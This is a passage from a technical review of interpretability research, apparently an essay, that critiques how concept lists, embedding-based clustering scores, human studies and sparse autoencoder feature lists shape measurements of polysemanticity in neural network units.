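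SAE latents have the same problem. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) describes two latents with the same coarse name, although clearly different pictures activated them. When the researchers added "christmas tree" and "tree in field" to the vocabulary, each latent got its own name. When they instead removed the shared name, the latents' names became "ornaments" and "branches".

The obvious remedy is a longer list, but Network Dissection needs hand-drawn masks for every new concept. Oikarinen and Weng avoid this by using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, which can score how well any word fits any picture. Their method looks for a word that fits the unit's most activating pictures, and lowers the word's score if it also fits other units' pictures. The list is a text file, by default the 20,000 most common English words, and a researcher can change it without changing the pictures.

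A longer list of concepts doesn't guarantee a good label. CLIP-Dissect labeled one unit "zebra" even though "stripes" was on the list and the unit probably just detects stripes.

### Joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

Mu and Andreas kept the hand-drawn masks but allowed a label to be a formula. Their program begins with the ten single concepts that have the highest IoU for a unit. It extends each one with another concept, joined by AND, OR or AND NOT, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum length. The program labeled one unit "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

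The formulas fit better than single concepts. Average IoU rose from 0.059 at formula length 1 to 0.099 at length 10. For the sports-field unit, IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.17.

The labels also became more distinctive as they got longer. Mu and Andreas labeled all 512 units in one layer and counted how many of the different labels belonged to only one unit. The share was 42% at length 1, 97% at length 3 and 100% at length 10. The 42% overstates how many units had a label to themselves, because it is a percentage of labels, not units. Each label of length 1 appeared 2.61 times on average (fifteen units shared "pool table"), so there were about 196 different labels, and only about 82 of the 512 units had a unique one.

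Mu and Andreas conclude that the units are much more specialized than Network Dissection had suggested. The percentages don't establish this, because there are so many more formulas than concepts. With 1,105 concepts and three ways to attach each new one, there are about 12 billion formulas of length 3 and more than 10³⁴ of length 10. Many of these are equivalent, but two units are unlikely to get the same formula unless their masks are almost identical. Similarly, if we described 512 people by ten physical traits instead of just eye color, hardly any would share a description, but the people would be no more unusual.

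Some of the extra terms make a label more likely to be unique without making it noticeably more accurate. At length 3, the formula for unit 0 is "reception OR work surface OR bar", with an IoU of 0.106. Extending it to length 10 adds terms such as "NOT bottle" and "NOT drawer" and raises the IoU to 0.107.

Mu and Andreas also applied the method to a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, with words and parts of speech as the main concepts. The share of unique labels rose from 39% with formulas of length 1 to 86% at length 3 and 100% at length 10. One would expect similar rises in two such different networks if the formulas were the main cause. A useful control would be to rotate the channels, as Bau and colleagues did, and label the resulting mixtures with formulas of length 10. If those labels were all unique too, uniqueness would not be evidence of specialization.

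Some formulas do pass the harder test of predicting what happens when someone alters a picture. The unit for water that isn't blue contributes strongly when the first network classifies a picture as a swimming hole. When Mu and Andreas made the water in such a picture blue, the network's answer changed to "grotto", so the term "NOT blue" had identified something that affected the network's answer. However, other networks made the same switch, so the cause may be the photographs they were all trained on rather than this particular unit.

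A label can be unique whether it joins unrelated concepts, like "cat OR car", or related ones, like "knife OR fork", so uniqueness doesn't tell us whether a unit is polysemantic. To estimate how many units joined unrelated concepts, Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 units and their length-10 formulas. They judged 40 of them (31%) to be polysemantic.

Of the other 88 units, 50 had formulas whose words were clearly related. Another ten detected narrower versions of a listed concept, like the water that isn't blue. In the remaining 28, the pictures had something in common that wasn't obvious from the words. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a unit that detects vertical rails, which Broden doesn't include as a concept. Someone who had only the formulas would probably have called these 28 units polysemantic too, raising the total from 31% to 68 units, or 53%.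 The increase comes from concepts that the two researchers recognized but that weren't on their list.

Even the lower figure depends on who is judging. Mu and Andreas count unit 2, which responds to islands, grass and water, as having one meaning. They call unit 4 polysemantic because it responds to columns and chandeliers, but its formula begins "courthouse OR throne room OR ballroom", so one could say it detects grand buildings.

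### Lists that the user chooses

La Rosa and Gilpin let users write the list themselves and group the concepts into sets, such as species, colors or body parts. A segmentation model, which divides pictures into named regions, then assigns every pixel to the best-fitting concept in each set. The program searches for formulas of up to three concepts, much as Mu and Andreas did, but separately for each of five ranges of the unit's activation.

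They tested this on ADE20k by comparing the resulting explanations with ones based on human annotations. The two versions shared 86% of their concepts in the lowest range of activations but only 56% in the highest. Some of the disagreements were about names. One version had "CD player" where the other had "video player", probably for the same sort of box. La Rosa and Gilpin tried to resolve such cases by replacing both concepts with a broader one from WordNet. They estimate that granularity affected 12% of the concepts, but WordNet could unify only a third of those. It had no suitable category for "cushion" and "pillow", for instance.

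If an explanation looks wrong, the user can add concepts and run the search again. One unit was labeled "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093, but its pictures seemed to show shops and shop windows. When La Rosa and Gilpin added those concepts, the new explanation included them and scored higher. They argue that users can't distort the results this way, because the program discards any suggestion that fits worse than the concepts it already has. This works well against concepts that fit badly, but it doesn't exclude "catomobile", which fits well.

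Unit 19 of the bird network is the clearest example of how the choice of list can change an explanation. La Rosa and Gilpin explained the same range of the unit's activation with three lists. A list of shapes, colors and species gave an explanation in terms of kinds and colors of birds, and a list of body parts gave one in terms of parts. The two lists combined gave the explanation with the highest score. La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that the unit recognizes certain species and colored birds as well as specific parts of these birds, and that the separate lists give a more complete picture.

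Every pixel of a bird belongs both to a species and to a body part, so the same activation can appear in both explanations. Adding the two explanations together therefore doesn't show that the unit has more meanings than it has under either list alone. If a unit responded only to the throats of one species of warbler, its label would be the species under the first list and "throat" under the second. The two lists need not give the same count, because neither refines the other. The high score for the combined lists doesn't mean much either, because any formula available with one list is also available with both.

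La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 people to rate explanations from 1 to 5. For the bird network, some explanations came from a segmentation model with a fixed list of concepts, which often produced labels like "bird" or "animal". On average, people rated these labels higher than the user-chosen concepts for matching the pictures (3.83 against 3.32), but much lower for relevance to the task (2.59 against 4.30). A coarse list can therefore give labels that are true more often but less useful.

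### 606 questions about a voxel

Brain imaging offers a close parallel. Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, recorded the brain activity of three people as they listened to stories. The scanner gives one measurement for each voxel, a cube of the brain 2.6 millimeters across. To find out whether voxels are polysemantic, the researchers had a language model answer a list of 606 yes-or-no questions about the text.

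For each voxel, they found the single question whose answers best predicted its activity and tested the prediction on new recordings. Predicted and actual activity had an average correlation of 0.056. What they call the full model, which presumably combines the answers to all 606 questions, reached 0.104 and did better for 79% of voxels. They take this as support for polysemanticity in many voxels. (A voxel contains a very large number of nerve cells, so it could be polysemantic even if every cell in it had one meaning.)

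The comparison doesn't rule out that a better question could close the gap. If the full model is a weighted sum of the answers, we can always close it trivially by defining a graded question whose answer is that sum. This question would predict the voxel exactly as well as the full model does, but no one could make sense of it.

Adding a more natural question to the list might also close some of the gap. The same study found a region of the brain that responds to times, such as "one o'clock", and to measurements, such as "fifty feet". Suppose a voxel responds to any mention of a quantity, and the list has one question about times and another about measurements but none about quantities. The two questions together will predict the voxel better than either alone, even though the voxel has only one meaning.

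Yes-or-no answers also lose information when a voxel's activity increases with how emotional a passage is, because they record only whether the passage is emotional. Combining several similar questions may help just by averaging out the language model's mistakes. The gap between 0.056 and 0.104 therefore shows that no single question on this list is enough for most voxels, but not that most voxels have several meanings.

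In a more direct test, Antonello and colleagues chose voxels for which their methods had produced two different explanations, and had a language model write stories to match each one. If both explanations were right, both kinds of story should have raised the voxel's activity, but usually only one did. The researchers suspect this is because they based the explanations on the phrases with the highest predicted activity, which is the same weakness that affects labels based on top-activating inputs.

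### The same units under nested lists

These studies show that a unit's labels depend on the list of concepts, but they don't show how much its measured polysemanticity depends on the list. To isolate that effect, a researcher would have to score the same units on the same inputs, with the same rule for strong activations, and change only the list. Each list should refine the one before it, for example from animals to dogs to breeds. No published study seems to have done this.

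A few studies compare concept lists, but they measure the quality of the labels instead of the number of meanings per neuron. Oikarinen and Weng labeled the units in the final layer of an image classifier, where the correct labels are known because each unit stands for one class. They kept the pictures the same and tried five lists of concepts. The scores below measure how similar the chosen labels were to the correct ones, with 1 as a perfect match.

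| List | Average similarity to the correct label |
|---|---|
| Broden concepts | 0.420 |
| 3,000 words | 0.416 |
| 10,000 words | 0.470 |
| 20,000 words | 0.526 |
| The 1,000 class names | 0.975 |

Longer word lists helped, but the list of class names did far better than one twenty times as long because it contained the correct labels. The longer lists probably include the shorter ones, but adding words doesn't refine the concepts already there. Adding "poodle" to a list that keeps "dog" gives the program another option without splitting "dog" into narrower categories.

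*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports a similar comparison for hidden-layer units, scoring each explanation by the correlation between the activations it predicts and the real ones. The average score was 0.338 with the 1,000 class names, 0.377 with a list of 8,438 concepts that included those names, and 0.356 with a list of 20,000 common words. The paper suggests that the longest list was noisier and lacked some of the precise terms.

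Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, labeled the same 64 units in three ways. CLIP-Dissect, with its list of 20,000 words, produced 22 different concepts, and GPT-4 produced 21. A method that draws on about two million Wikipedia categories produced 69, which is more than the number of units because some labels combine two concepts. The methods differed as well as the lists, so the comparison can't show which of the two caused the difference in counts. Not all of the two million categories could be used as labels, because the pictures are linked to the categories only through the objects that people had tagged in ADE20k. A label has to be one of those objects or a broader category that contains it.

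A proper nested-list experiment would not take much work. Researchers could label the inputs once with the finest concepts, then merge these into coarser lists, as La Rosa and Gilpin did with WordNet. They would also have to fix the rule for when two labels count as the same. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), for example, gives a unit several labels but drops those whose CLIP similarity exceeds 0.81. A different cutoff could give the same unit a different number of labels.

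Splitting concepts can't lower the simple or effective counts, so a rise in the average count under finer lists would prove nothing. A more informative test would be whether the units stay in roughly the same order from most to least polysemantic. The researchers could also compare each real merger with random mergers of the same size, a control that Philippov and colleagues used for lexicographers. If merging knives, forks and spoons into cutlery lowers the counts much more than merging knives with two randomly chosen concepts, the units' responses follow the category of cutlery to some extent. That would be a fact about the network, even though someone had to think of the category before testing it.

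However, one series of nested lists would not be enough. Describing unit 19 of the bird network would take at least two series, one for species and one for body parts, and the two share concepts only at a level as fine as "the throat of a warbler".

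## Scores that cluster a unit's inputs

Several recent scores try to avoid a fixed list of concepts, or at least to rely on one less. To compute each score, researchers collect the inputs that strongly activate a unit, convert each input into an embedding, sort the embeddings into clusters, and compare the clusters. An embedding is a list of numbers that another neural network produces for a text or picture. That network is trained to give similar inputs similar numbers, so a unit counts as polysemantic if its clusters lie far apart.

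*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) applies the recipe to language models. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) applies it to image classifiers, and so do Gupta and Kumar. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) applies it to image classifiers that have a layer of learned concepts just before the output.

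| Score | Embedding model | Number of clusters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | gte-Qwen2 (text) | Always 5 | Average similarity of the clusters' descriptions |
| SemanticLens | DINOv2 (images) | Always 2 | 1 minus the similarity of the clusters |
| Polysemanticity Index | CLIP (images and text) | 2 to 5, whichever separates best | Product of three factors |
| Visual Polysemanticity Score | DINOv2 (images) | 2 to 6, whichever separates best | Share of units whose clusters pass a cutoff |

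Each of these settings takes over part of the word list's role. The embedding model determines which inputs count as alike. If it placed everything with two round, shiny parts close together, unit 55's cat faces and car fronts would form a single cluster. An embedding model trained only to tell dog breeds apart would scatter the inputs of a general dog unit. The embedding model is also separate from the network under study, and the two may group the same inputs differently. The number of clusters limits how many meanings a unit can have. A cutoff, if there is one, determines how different two groups must be to count as separate.

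All of these scores require splitting a unit's inputs into at least two clusters, even if the unit is monosemantic. The score then depends on how similar the clusters are.

### PRISM: five clusters

For each unit, Kopf and colleagues average the activation over 512-token excerpts of web text and take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly across the top 1%. Meanings that activate the unit less strongly are more likely to appear in this sample than in a top-ten list. They embed the excerpts and sort them into five clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centers, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats.

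A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then reads the 20 most activating excerpts in each cluster, with the most active tokens in brackets, and writes a short description of the cluster. The score is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of these five descriptions, over all ten pairs. A low score means the unit is polysemantic.

Kopf and colleagues' main example is unit 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had listed as "possibly monosemantic". PRISM's descriptions of what activates the unit include numbers and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before various kinds of noun. To check each description, they had Gemini write ten texts that fit it and compared the unit's activation on these with its activation on 1,000 random texts. For each of these three descriptions, a fitting text activated the unit more strongly than a random one at least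 98% of the time.

The unit may well be polysemantic, but a simpler explanation is that it responds only to "a" and "an". "A week", "a dozen" and "I had a lovely time" all contain an indefinite article, and the cluster described in terms of articles had the highest average activation of the three (0.75, against 0.46 and 0.42). Such a unit could pass all three tests if the texts about quantities and experiences happened to contain many indefinite articles. PRISM would tend to split it because it embeds the whole excerpt rather than the token that activated the unit, so a recipe and a court report would land in different clusters even if the same word was responsible in both. Testing the unit on texts about quantities that contain no articles would help distinguish the two explanations.

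Always using five clusters causes another problem. Suppose two descriptions of the same concept have a similarity of 0.9 and two descriptions of different concepts have a similarity of 0.3. A unit with five concepts, one per cluster, scores 0.3. A unit with two concepts scores 0.54 if k-means gives three clusters to one concept and two to the other, but 0.66 if the split is four to one. The split depends on how widely each concept's excerpts spread out in the embedding, which has little to do with how many concepts the unit has. With only two clusters, the two-concept unit would score 0.3, the same as the five-concept unit with five.

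Kopf and colleagues tried other numbers of clusters on GPT-2 XL, but they report only how well the descriptions fit, not how the polysemanticity scores changed. Each figure below is the probability that a text written to fit the description activates the unit more than a random text does, so 0.5 is chance.

| Clusters | Best description per unit | Average description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
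| 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

They attribute the falling average to coherent patterns splitting into clusters that are hard to tell apart. If so, five clusters may already be too many for many of these units. The rise in the best score is partly due to chance, since the best of ten attempts will usually beat the best of three. When they gave each unit five descriptions drawn at random from other units, the average score was 0.52, but the best still reached 0.65.

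Descriptions can also be similar but wrong. The most monosemantic units by PRISM's score were latents from Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2, yet their descriptions had an average fit of 0.43, which is worse than guessing. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the five descriptions were often hardly more alike than descriptions of unrelated neurons. These neurons may be very mixed, but the average fit was only 0.52, so the descriptions may instead have missed what the neurons respond to, and the score can't distinguish between the two.

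Kopf and colleagues also asked seven people to describe the clusters for each of eight units and rate how similar the descriptions were, from 0 to 1. The ratings mostly followed PRISM's scores. One GPT-2 XL neuron got 0.40 from people and 0.38 from PRISM, while two Gemma latents that PRISM scored as monosemantic got 0.90 and 0.80 from people. But the participants received the five clusters ready-made, so their ratings support Gemini's labels and the similarity measure but don't test the clustering.

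### SemanticLens: two clusters

Dreyer and colleagues take the pictures that most activate a unit, crop them to the region responsible, and sort their embeddings into two clusters. They add up the embeddings in each cluster to get two totals, *s*₁ and *s*₂, and calculate

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(*s*₁, *s*₂).

This is 0 if the totals point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The general formula allows more than two clusters and averages over the pairs, but they use two throughout.

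The formula measures how far apart the two clusters are, so a unit with more meanings can get a lower score. Suppose that any two distinct concepts have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and that all pictures of one concept have the same embedding. A unit that responds equally to two concepts scores 0.5. If a unit responds equally to four concepts and each cluster contains two of them, the score falls to 0.33, because each cluster's total blends two concepts and the blends are more alike than the individual concepts. If one cluster contains three concepts and the other contains one, the score is 0.39.

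The formula also ignores cluster sizes, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. If one stray picture out of 50 forms its own cluster, it counts as much as the other 49 together. The effective count of clusters for that unit would be about 1.1.

To compare the score with human judgment, Dreyer and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the 20 image patches that most activated a unit and asked how many themes they saw. An answer of "one" counted as 0, "two" and "three or more" both counted as 1, and "no common theme" counted as 0.5. They report correlations above 0.74 between their interpretability measures and people's judgments. Their polysemanticity formula did better than two alternatives based on how similar the patches were overall. Because the study scored "two" and "three or more" the same, it could not have shown that a unit with four concepts can score lower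 than a unit with two.

Each task also included a control question, where the patches came either from one clear unit or from a mixture of two. Dreyer and colleagues discarded results with less than 72% of these correct, which left 85 of 108. This precaution is sensible because the workers earn more by hurrying, but it may also remove careful people who have an unusually broad or narrow idea of what a theme is. Lexicographers, who work carefully, differ in the same way.

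### The Polysemanticity Index: three factors

Gupta and Kumar's index is the product of three factors, so a unit scores well only if all three are high. They calculate it for channels in ResNet-50, using the 50 patches that most activate each channel.

The first factor is how well the patches separate into clusters. For each patch, let *a* be its average distance from the other patches in its cluster and *b* its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

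(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

which is close to 1 when clusters are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they run into each other. The program tries two to five clusters and keeps the number with the highest average silhouette.

The second factor is how closely the clusters match the class labels of the images. The third, distinctness, is how clearly each cluster can be named. The program averages the embeddings in a cluster, finds the two phrases on a list that best match the average, and subtracts the second similarity from the first, so a large difference means that one phrase fits the cluster much better than the others.

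Each factor then goes through a correction for chance. If *x* is the raw value, and *μ* and *s* are its mean and standard deviation over 20 randomized versions of the data, the corrected value is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)), where *z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *s*.

A value no better than chance becomes 0.5, and one far above chance approaches 1. A unit at chance on all three factors therefore scores 0.125.

Distinctness depends heavily on the list of phrases. Suppose a cluster of dog faces has a similarity of 0.30 to "dog" and 0.22 to the runner-up, "cat", a difference of 0.08. Adding "puppy" to the list, with a similarity of 0.29, shrinks the difference to 0.01, although the unit, the patches and the clusters are the same. A finer vocabulary can easily lower distinctness, though it can never lower the simple or effective count.

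The list may already contain such rivals. Gupta and Kumar put 267 names and concepts into six sentence templates each, which gives 1,602 prompts. They compare the two best prompts and do not mention pooling the templates. If they did not pool them, the runner-up may often be the same word in a different sentence.

Distinctness also never compares the clusters with one another. If a unit's patches formed one cluster of dog faces seen from the front and another of dog faces in profile, both would match "dog", and the unit would score well as long as no other label matched nearly as well. Gupta and Kumar give a channel for dog faces as an example of low distinctness. Given their formula, this may be because the class names include several breeds that match the same pictures about equally well.

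The correction for the first factor has a more basic flaw. To imitate embeddings with no cluster structure, Gupta and Kumar rotate the whole set at random. A rotation changes the coordinates but, as they point out themselves, it preserves distances. The silhouette is calculated entirely from distances, so every rotated version has the same silhouette as the original. Then *x* equals *μ*, and the corrected value is 0.5 for every unit, whether its patches form two tight clusters or none at all. (K-means starts from random centers, so small differences could appear in practice.)

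Yet they report that this factor alone perfectly separates real units from randomized ones in the deeper of the two layers they tested. The published procedure should not give that result, so their code presumably does something else. Drawing 50 patches at random from the whole dataset would be a better comparison because it would change the distances. One of their two options for randomizing distinctness, shuffling which phrase goes with which embedding, has the same flaw, since reordering a list doesn't change its two highest values.

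The order of Gupta and Kumar's rankings changes a lot when they use only 40 of the original 50 patches, although they describe the rankings as robust.

They found higher scores in the deeper layer and concluded that polysemanticity emerges with depth. But the high-scoring units in the shallower layer respond to textures and simple patterns, while those in the deeper layer respond to objects and their parts. Class labels and ordinary names describe objects and parts better than they describe textures and patterns, so two of the three factors could rise with depth even if the number of meanings per unit stayed the same.

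To test the clusters causally, Gupta and Kumar replaced the patch that most activated each of ten high-scoring units. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the unit's usual range, while a patch from the unit's other cluster lowered it. They take this to confirm the clusters, but it is a strange result for a polysemantic unit. The patches in both clusters are among the 50 that activate the unit most strongly, so a patch from either one should have kept the activation high.

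### Two scores that disagree

Alshami and colleagues compare two polysemanticity scores on the same five concept bottleneck models. These image classifiers first calculate an activation for each of many concepts, then classify the picture from those activations alone. All five learn their concepts instead of using a list chosen beforehand, and three use SAEs to do this. The units being scored are therefore learned concepts, not ordinary neurons.

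One of the scores is the entropy score from *CoE*, in which a model describes the pictures that most activate a unit. Alshami and colleagues used 15 pictures per concept. All five models scored as highly polysemantic on all three datasets, and two of them, CFM and MSAE, were among the worst. This contradicted user studies by the models' developers, which had found the concepts largely monosemantic.

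Alshami and colleagues attribute the high scores to the masks that cut out the relevant part of each picture and to the use of language, which may give different-looking things the same name. But giving different-looking things the same name would lower the scores, so it can't explain why they were so high.

The entries that *CoE* adds to short lists of descriptions could explain it, since each has a count of one. Suppose all 15 pictures receive the same description and the method pads the list to 15 entries. The real description then has a share of 15/29 and each of the 14 fillers has 1/29, which gives a score of 0.73. Two descriptions in nearly equal shares give 0.83 with the same kind of padding, and 15 different descriptions give 1. That much padding would make even a perfectly monosemantic concept look highly polysemantic.

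The other score, their own Visual Polysemanticity Score, uses no descriptions. For each of the 15 pictures, they average the embeddings of its regions, giving more weight to regions that activate the concept. They then cluster these averages into two, three, four, five and six groups and keep the highest average silhouette. If it exceeds a cutoff, they count the concept as polysemantic. The model's score is the share of its concepts above the cutoff.

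By this score, CFM and MSAE are the least polysemantic models on all three datasets. On a fourth dataset, the photograph collection COCO, 33% of CFM's concepts and 39% of MSAE's scored above a cutoff of 0.10, compared with 38%, 62% and 65% for the other three models.

These percentages depend on the cutoff, and with a strict one, every model looks largely monosemantic. Alshami and colleagues therefore report results for a range of cutoffs. They also repeated the analysis with two other embedding models. CFM and MSAE remained the lowest at cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.10, but at higher cutoffs the differences narrowed and some of the rankings changed. So a model's share of polysemantic concepts is defined only for a given cutoff, but the comparison between models holds over part of the range.

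They then had 45 people judge 60 concepts, each from five highlighted image regions. The participants agreed with one another fairly well, at 0.698 on a scale that, like kappa, corrects for chance. The rank correlation with their judgments was 0.513 for the visual score and 0.175 for the entropy score, so the entropy score agrees only weakly with people's judgments of individual concepts.

Alshami and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish a significant difference between the two scores. The p-values are also odd. A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relationship, so with the same data the stronger correlation should have the smaller p-value. Instead, the stronger correlation has a p-value of 0.023 and the weaker one has 0.002. Those values would fit about 20 data points for the visual score and about 300 for the entropy score.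 If the visual score was compared with ratings averaged over participants and the entropy score with individual ratings, the comparison was unfair to the entropy score, because individual ratings are noisier.

### Can people recognize the pattern?

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues test human recognition directly, without clusters. They recruited 481 people for three online experiments. In each trial, a participant saw nine pictures on the right that strongly activated a unit, nine on the left that barely activated it, and two in the middle. The participant had to choose the middle picture that belonged with those on the right, so guessing would be correct half the time.

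They compared neurons with directions that an algorithm had learned from the same layers, pairing each neuron with one direction.

| Experiment | Network | Correct for neurons | Correct for learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In the first experiment, Colin and colleagues noticed that participants could sometimes succeed without recognizing the pattern. If the pictures on the left and one of the middle pictures show monkeys, a participant can correctly choose the other middle picture without knowing what the pictures on the right have in common. In the later experiments they therefore chose left-hand pictures with the same ImageNet labels as those on the right, or with labels close to them in WordNet's hierarchy. They consider this control only partly successful. Accuracy on ResNet50 fell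 by less than three points for neurons and rose slightly for learned directions, so either the shortcut had made little difference or the control left much of it in place.

High accuracy in this task doesn't mean that a unit has one meaning. If the pictures on the right showed cat faces and car fronts, most people would correctly choose a cat over a bowl of soup. The task measures how recognizable a unit's inputs are, and two familiar patterns may be as recognizable as one.

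The advantage of the learned directions is ambiguous for a similar reason. The algorithm found ten directions from the 300 pictures that most activated a neuron, and Colin and colleagues kept the one that was most often the strongest. For a neuron that responds to cutlery, that direction might respond only to forks. Forks are easier to match than cutlery in general, so accuracy would rise even though the neuron already had a single meaning.

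The shortcut also matters for the user studies of the automated scores. Participants who count themes or rate descriptions rely on categories they already have, just as people in the first experiment could rely on knowing what a monkey is. A score that agrees with them may have reproduced the human vocabulary, even though no one wrote out a list of labels.

### Dependence on the test dataset

All of these methods describe a unit only through the inputs that researchers try. The best-known warning about this is neuron 221 in BERT, which responds to questions about songs in one dataset and to historical events in another. A clustering score might well rate the neuron as monosemantic on either dataset alone, but it should find at least two groups when the datasets are combined.

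Pooling datasets doesn't fully solve the problem. If song questions activate the neuron more strongly than historical passages do, they may fill all of the top 50 places, and the sample would again miss the second meaning. Researchers could take a fixed number of inputs from each dataset, but the result would then depend on the proportions they chose. With equal numbers of song questions and historical passages, the neuron's effective count is 2. With nine song questions for every historical passage, it is about 1.4.

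The dataset also determines which units get a score. DN-CBM, one of the models Alshami and colleagues tested, has 6,144 learned concepts, but only 1,257 were active on any of the bird photographs in one test set. Its score on those photographs therefore describes at most about a fifth of its concepts.

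## Feature lists learned from the network

The scores described so far rely on concept lists and embedding models from outside the network under study. An SAE learns its list from the network's own activations, without any labels. If every SAE trained on a layer learned the same list, researchers could use it to count the meanings of that layer's units without choosing the concepts themselves.

### Reconstruction and sparsity

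For each input, an SAE approximates the activations *x* of a layer as a weighted sum:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ.

Each *d* is a direction, which stays the same for every input, and the *f* beside it is that latent's activation on this particular input. Activations can't be negative, and *b* is a constant. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained their SAEs to minimize the average of

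(squared reconstruction error) + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ).

The second term penalizes the total activation, which pushes most latents to zero on any given input. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the sum by halving an activation and doubling the length of its direction.

The researcher chooses the length of the list, *m*, and how many latents can be active at once, either indirectly through λ or, in other SAEs, by keeping only the *k* highest activations.

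Sparsity matters because a list with more directions than the layer has neurons can reproduce the same activations in infinitely many ways. But *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that even the sparse solution isn't generally unique. For it to be unique, the list must meet further conditions, such as having no two directions that are too similar, and it is poorly understood whether the lists SAEs learn meet them.

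Some evidence suggests that the lists reflect more than chance. Bricken and colleagues trained two small language models from different random starting points, then trained an SAE on each. A typical latent in one SAE had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the other, compared with 0.46 for a typical neuron and its best match in the other model.

### Feature splitting

These models have a single layer of 512 neurons, and Bricken and colleagues tried lists of 512 to 131,072 latents. With 512 latents, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and symbols. With 4,096, three did, and with 16,384, many more did. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

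Two of the three latents were easy to describe, since one responded more to letters within base64 and the other to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. They found that it responded to base64 that encodes plain text. Learning the feature list from the network has an advantage here, because hardly anyone would have listed that concept in advance.

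However, the number of meanings a neuron has now depends on the length of the list. A neuron that responded to all base64 would have one meaning under the shortest list and three under the next. Longer lists aren't always refinements of shorter ones, either. Bricken and colleagues found that features may both split and merge from one list size to the next. Where they merge, a longer list could lower a neuron's simple or effective count, which refinement can never do.

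Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE with an unlimited list would return an idealized set of "true features", which shorter lists summarize. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that the objective above instead favors a less useful list with one latent per input, except that inputs in the same direction from *b* can share one. This is close to the extreme inventory in which each input is its own concept. Suppose an input's activations are the sum of two directions at right angles, each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single latent pointing at that input would reconstruct it equally well with an activation of only √2, or about 1.41. Adding such a latent therefore lowers the penalty, as long as the list has room.

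The sparsity setting also affects how finely a list divides things. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out a simple case. Suppose apples, bananas and pears each have a direction that combines a shared "fruit" part of length 1 with an individual part of length α, at right angles to all the others. An input contains *k* of the fruits, and the SAE pays a fixed penalty λ for each active latent. Separate latents for the fruits reconstruct the input perfectly and cost λ*k*. A single "fruit" latent costs only λ but misses the individual parts, which adds an error of α²*k*. The single latent is therefore cheaper when

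λ > α²*k* / (*k* − 1).

For three fruits and α² = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75. A researcher should therefore get three concepts by setting λ to 0.7 and one by setting it to 0.8, from the same activations. The formula covers only these two options, but a real SAE can mix them. When Zhang, Yuan and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data of this kind, the switch happened close to the predicted threshold in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the list included a parent latent alongside the individual ones.

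### Absorption

Splitting produces concepts that people recognize, but *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a less orderly change. In one SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S. It is active on most of them but not on "short", where another latent, 1085, is active instead. Latent 1085 responds to "short" in its various spellings.

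Chanin and colleagues removed latents one at a time to find which one carried the information that "short" starts with S, measuring how strongly the model still favored the right letter. Removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they repeated the test after taking out the part of its direction that pointed toward "starts with S", the effect was no longer significant. For that word, this specific latent supplied the first-letter information in place of the general "starts with S" latent, which they call absorption.

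The arithmetic is the same as in Dorrell's example. Separate latents for "starts with S" and "short" have a total activation of 2, while one latent that combines them has an activation of only √2. In an SAE that keeps the *k* highest activations, combining the two also leaves room for another latent. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at once.

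Because of absorption, a feature list learned from the network's activations can include "starts with S, except for 'short'", which is hardly more natural than "catomobile". Under such a list, a neuron that responded to every word starting with S would have at least two meanings.

Changing the training objective changes the list of features. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, prove for a pair of latents that both kinds of sparsity favor splitting and absorption when the reconstruction is equally good. They add a term to the objective that penalizes latents with similar directions for dividing a concept between them, each covering some of the inputs. This reduced both problems without making the reconstruction worse. The researchers decided that "starts with S" should be one unbroken concept, though most people would call the new list better.

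### The case against canonical units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. Atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They argue that shorter lists are incomplete and that longer ones aren't atomic.

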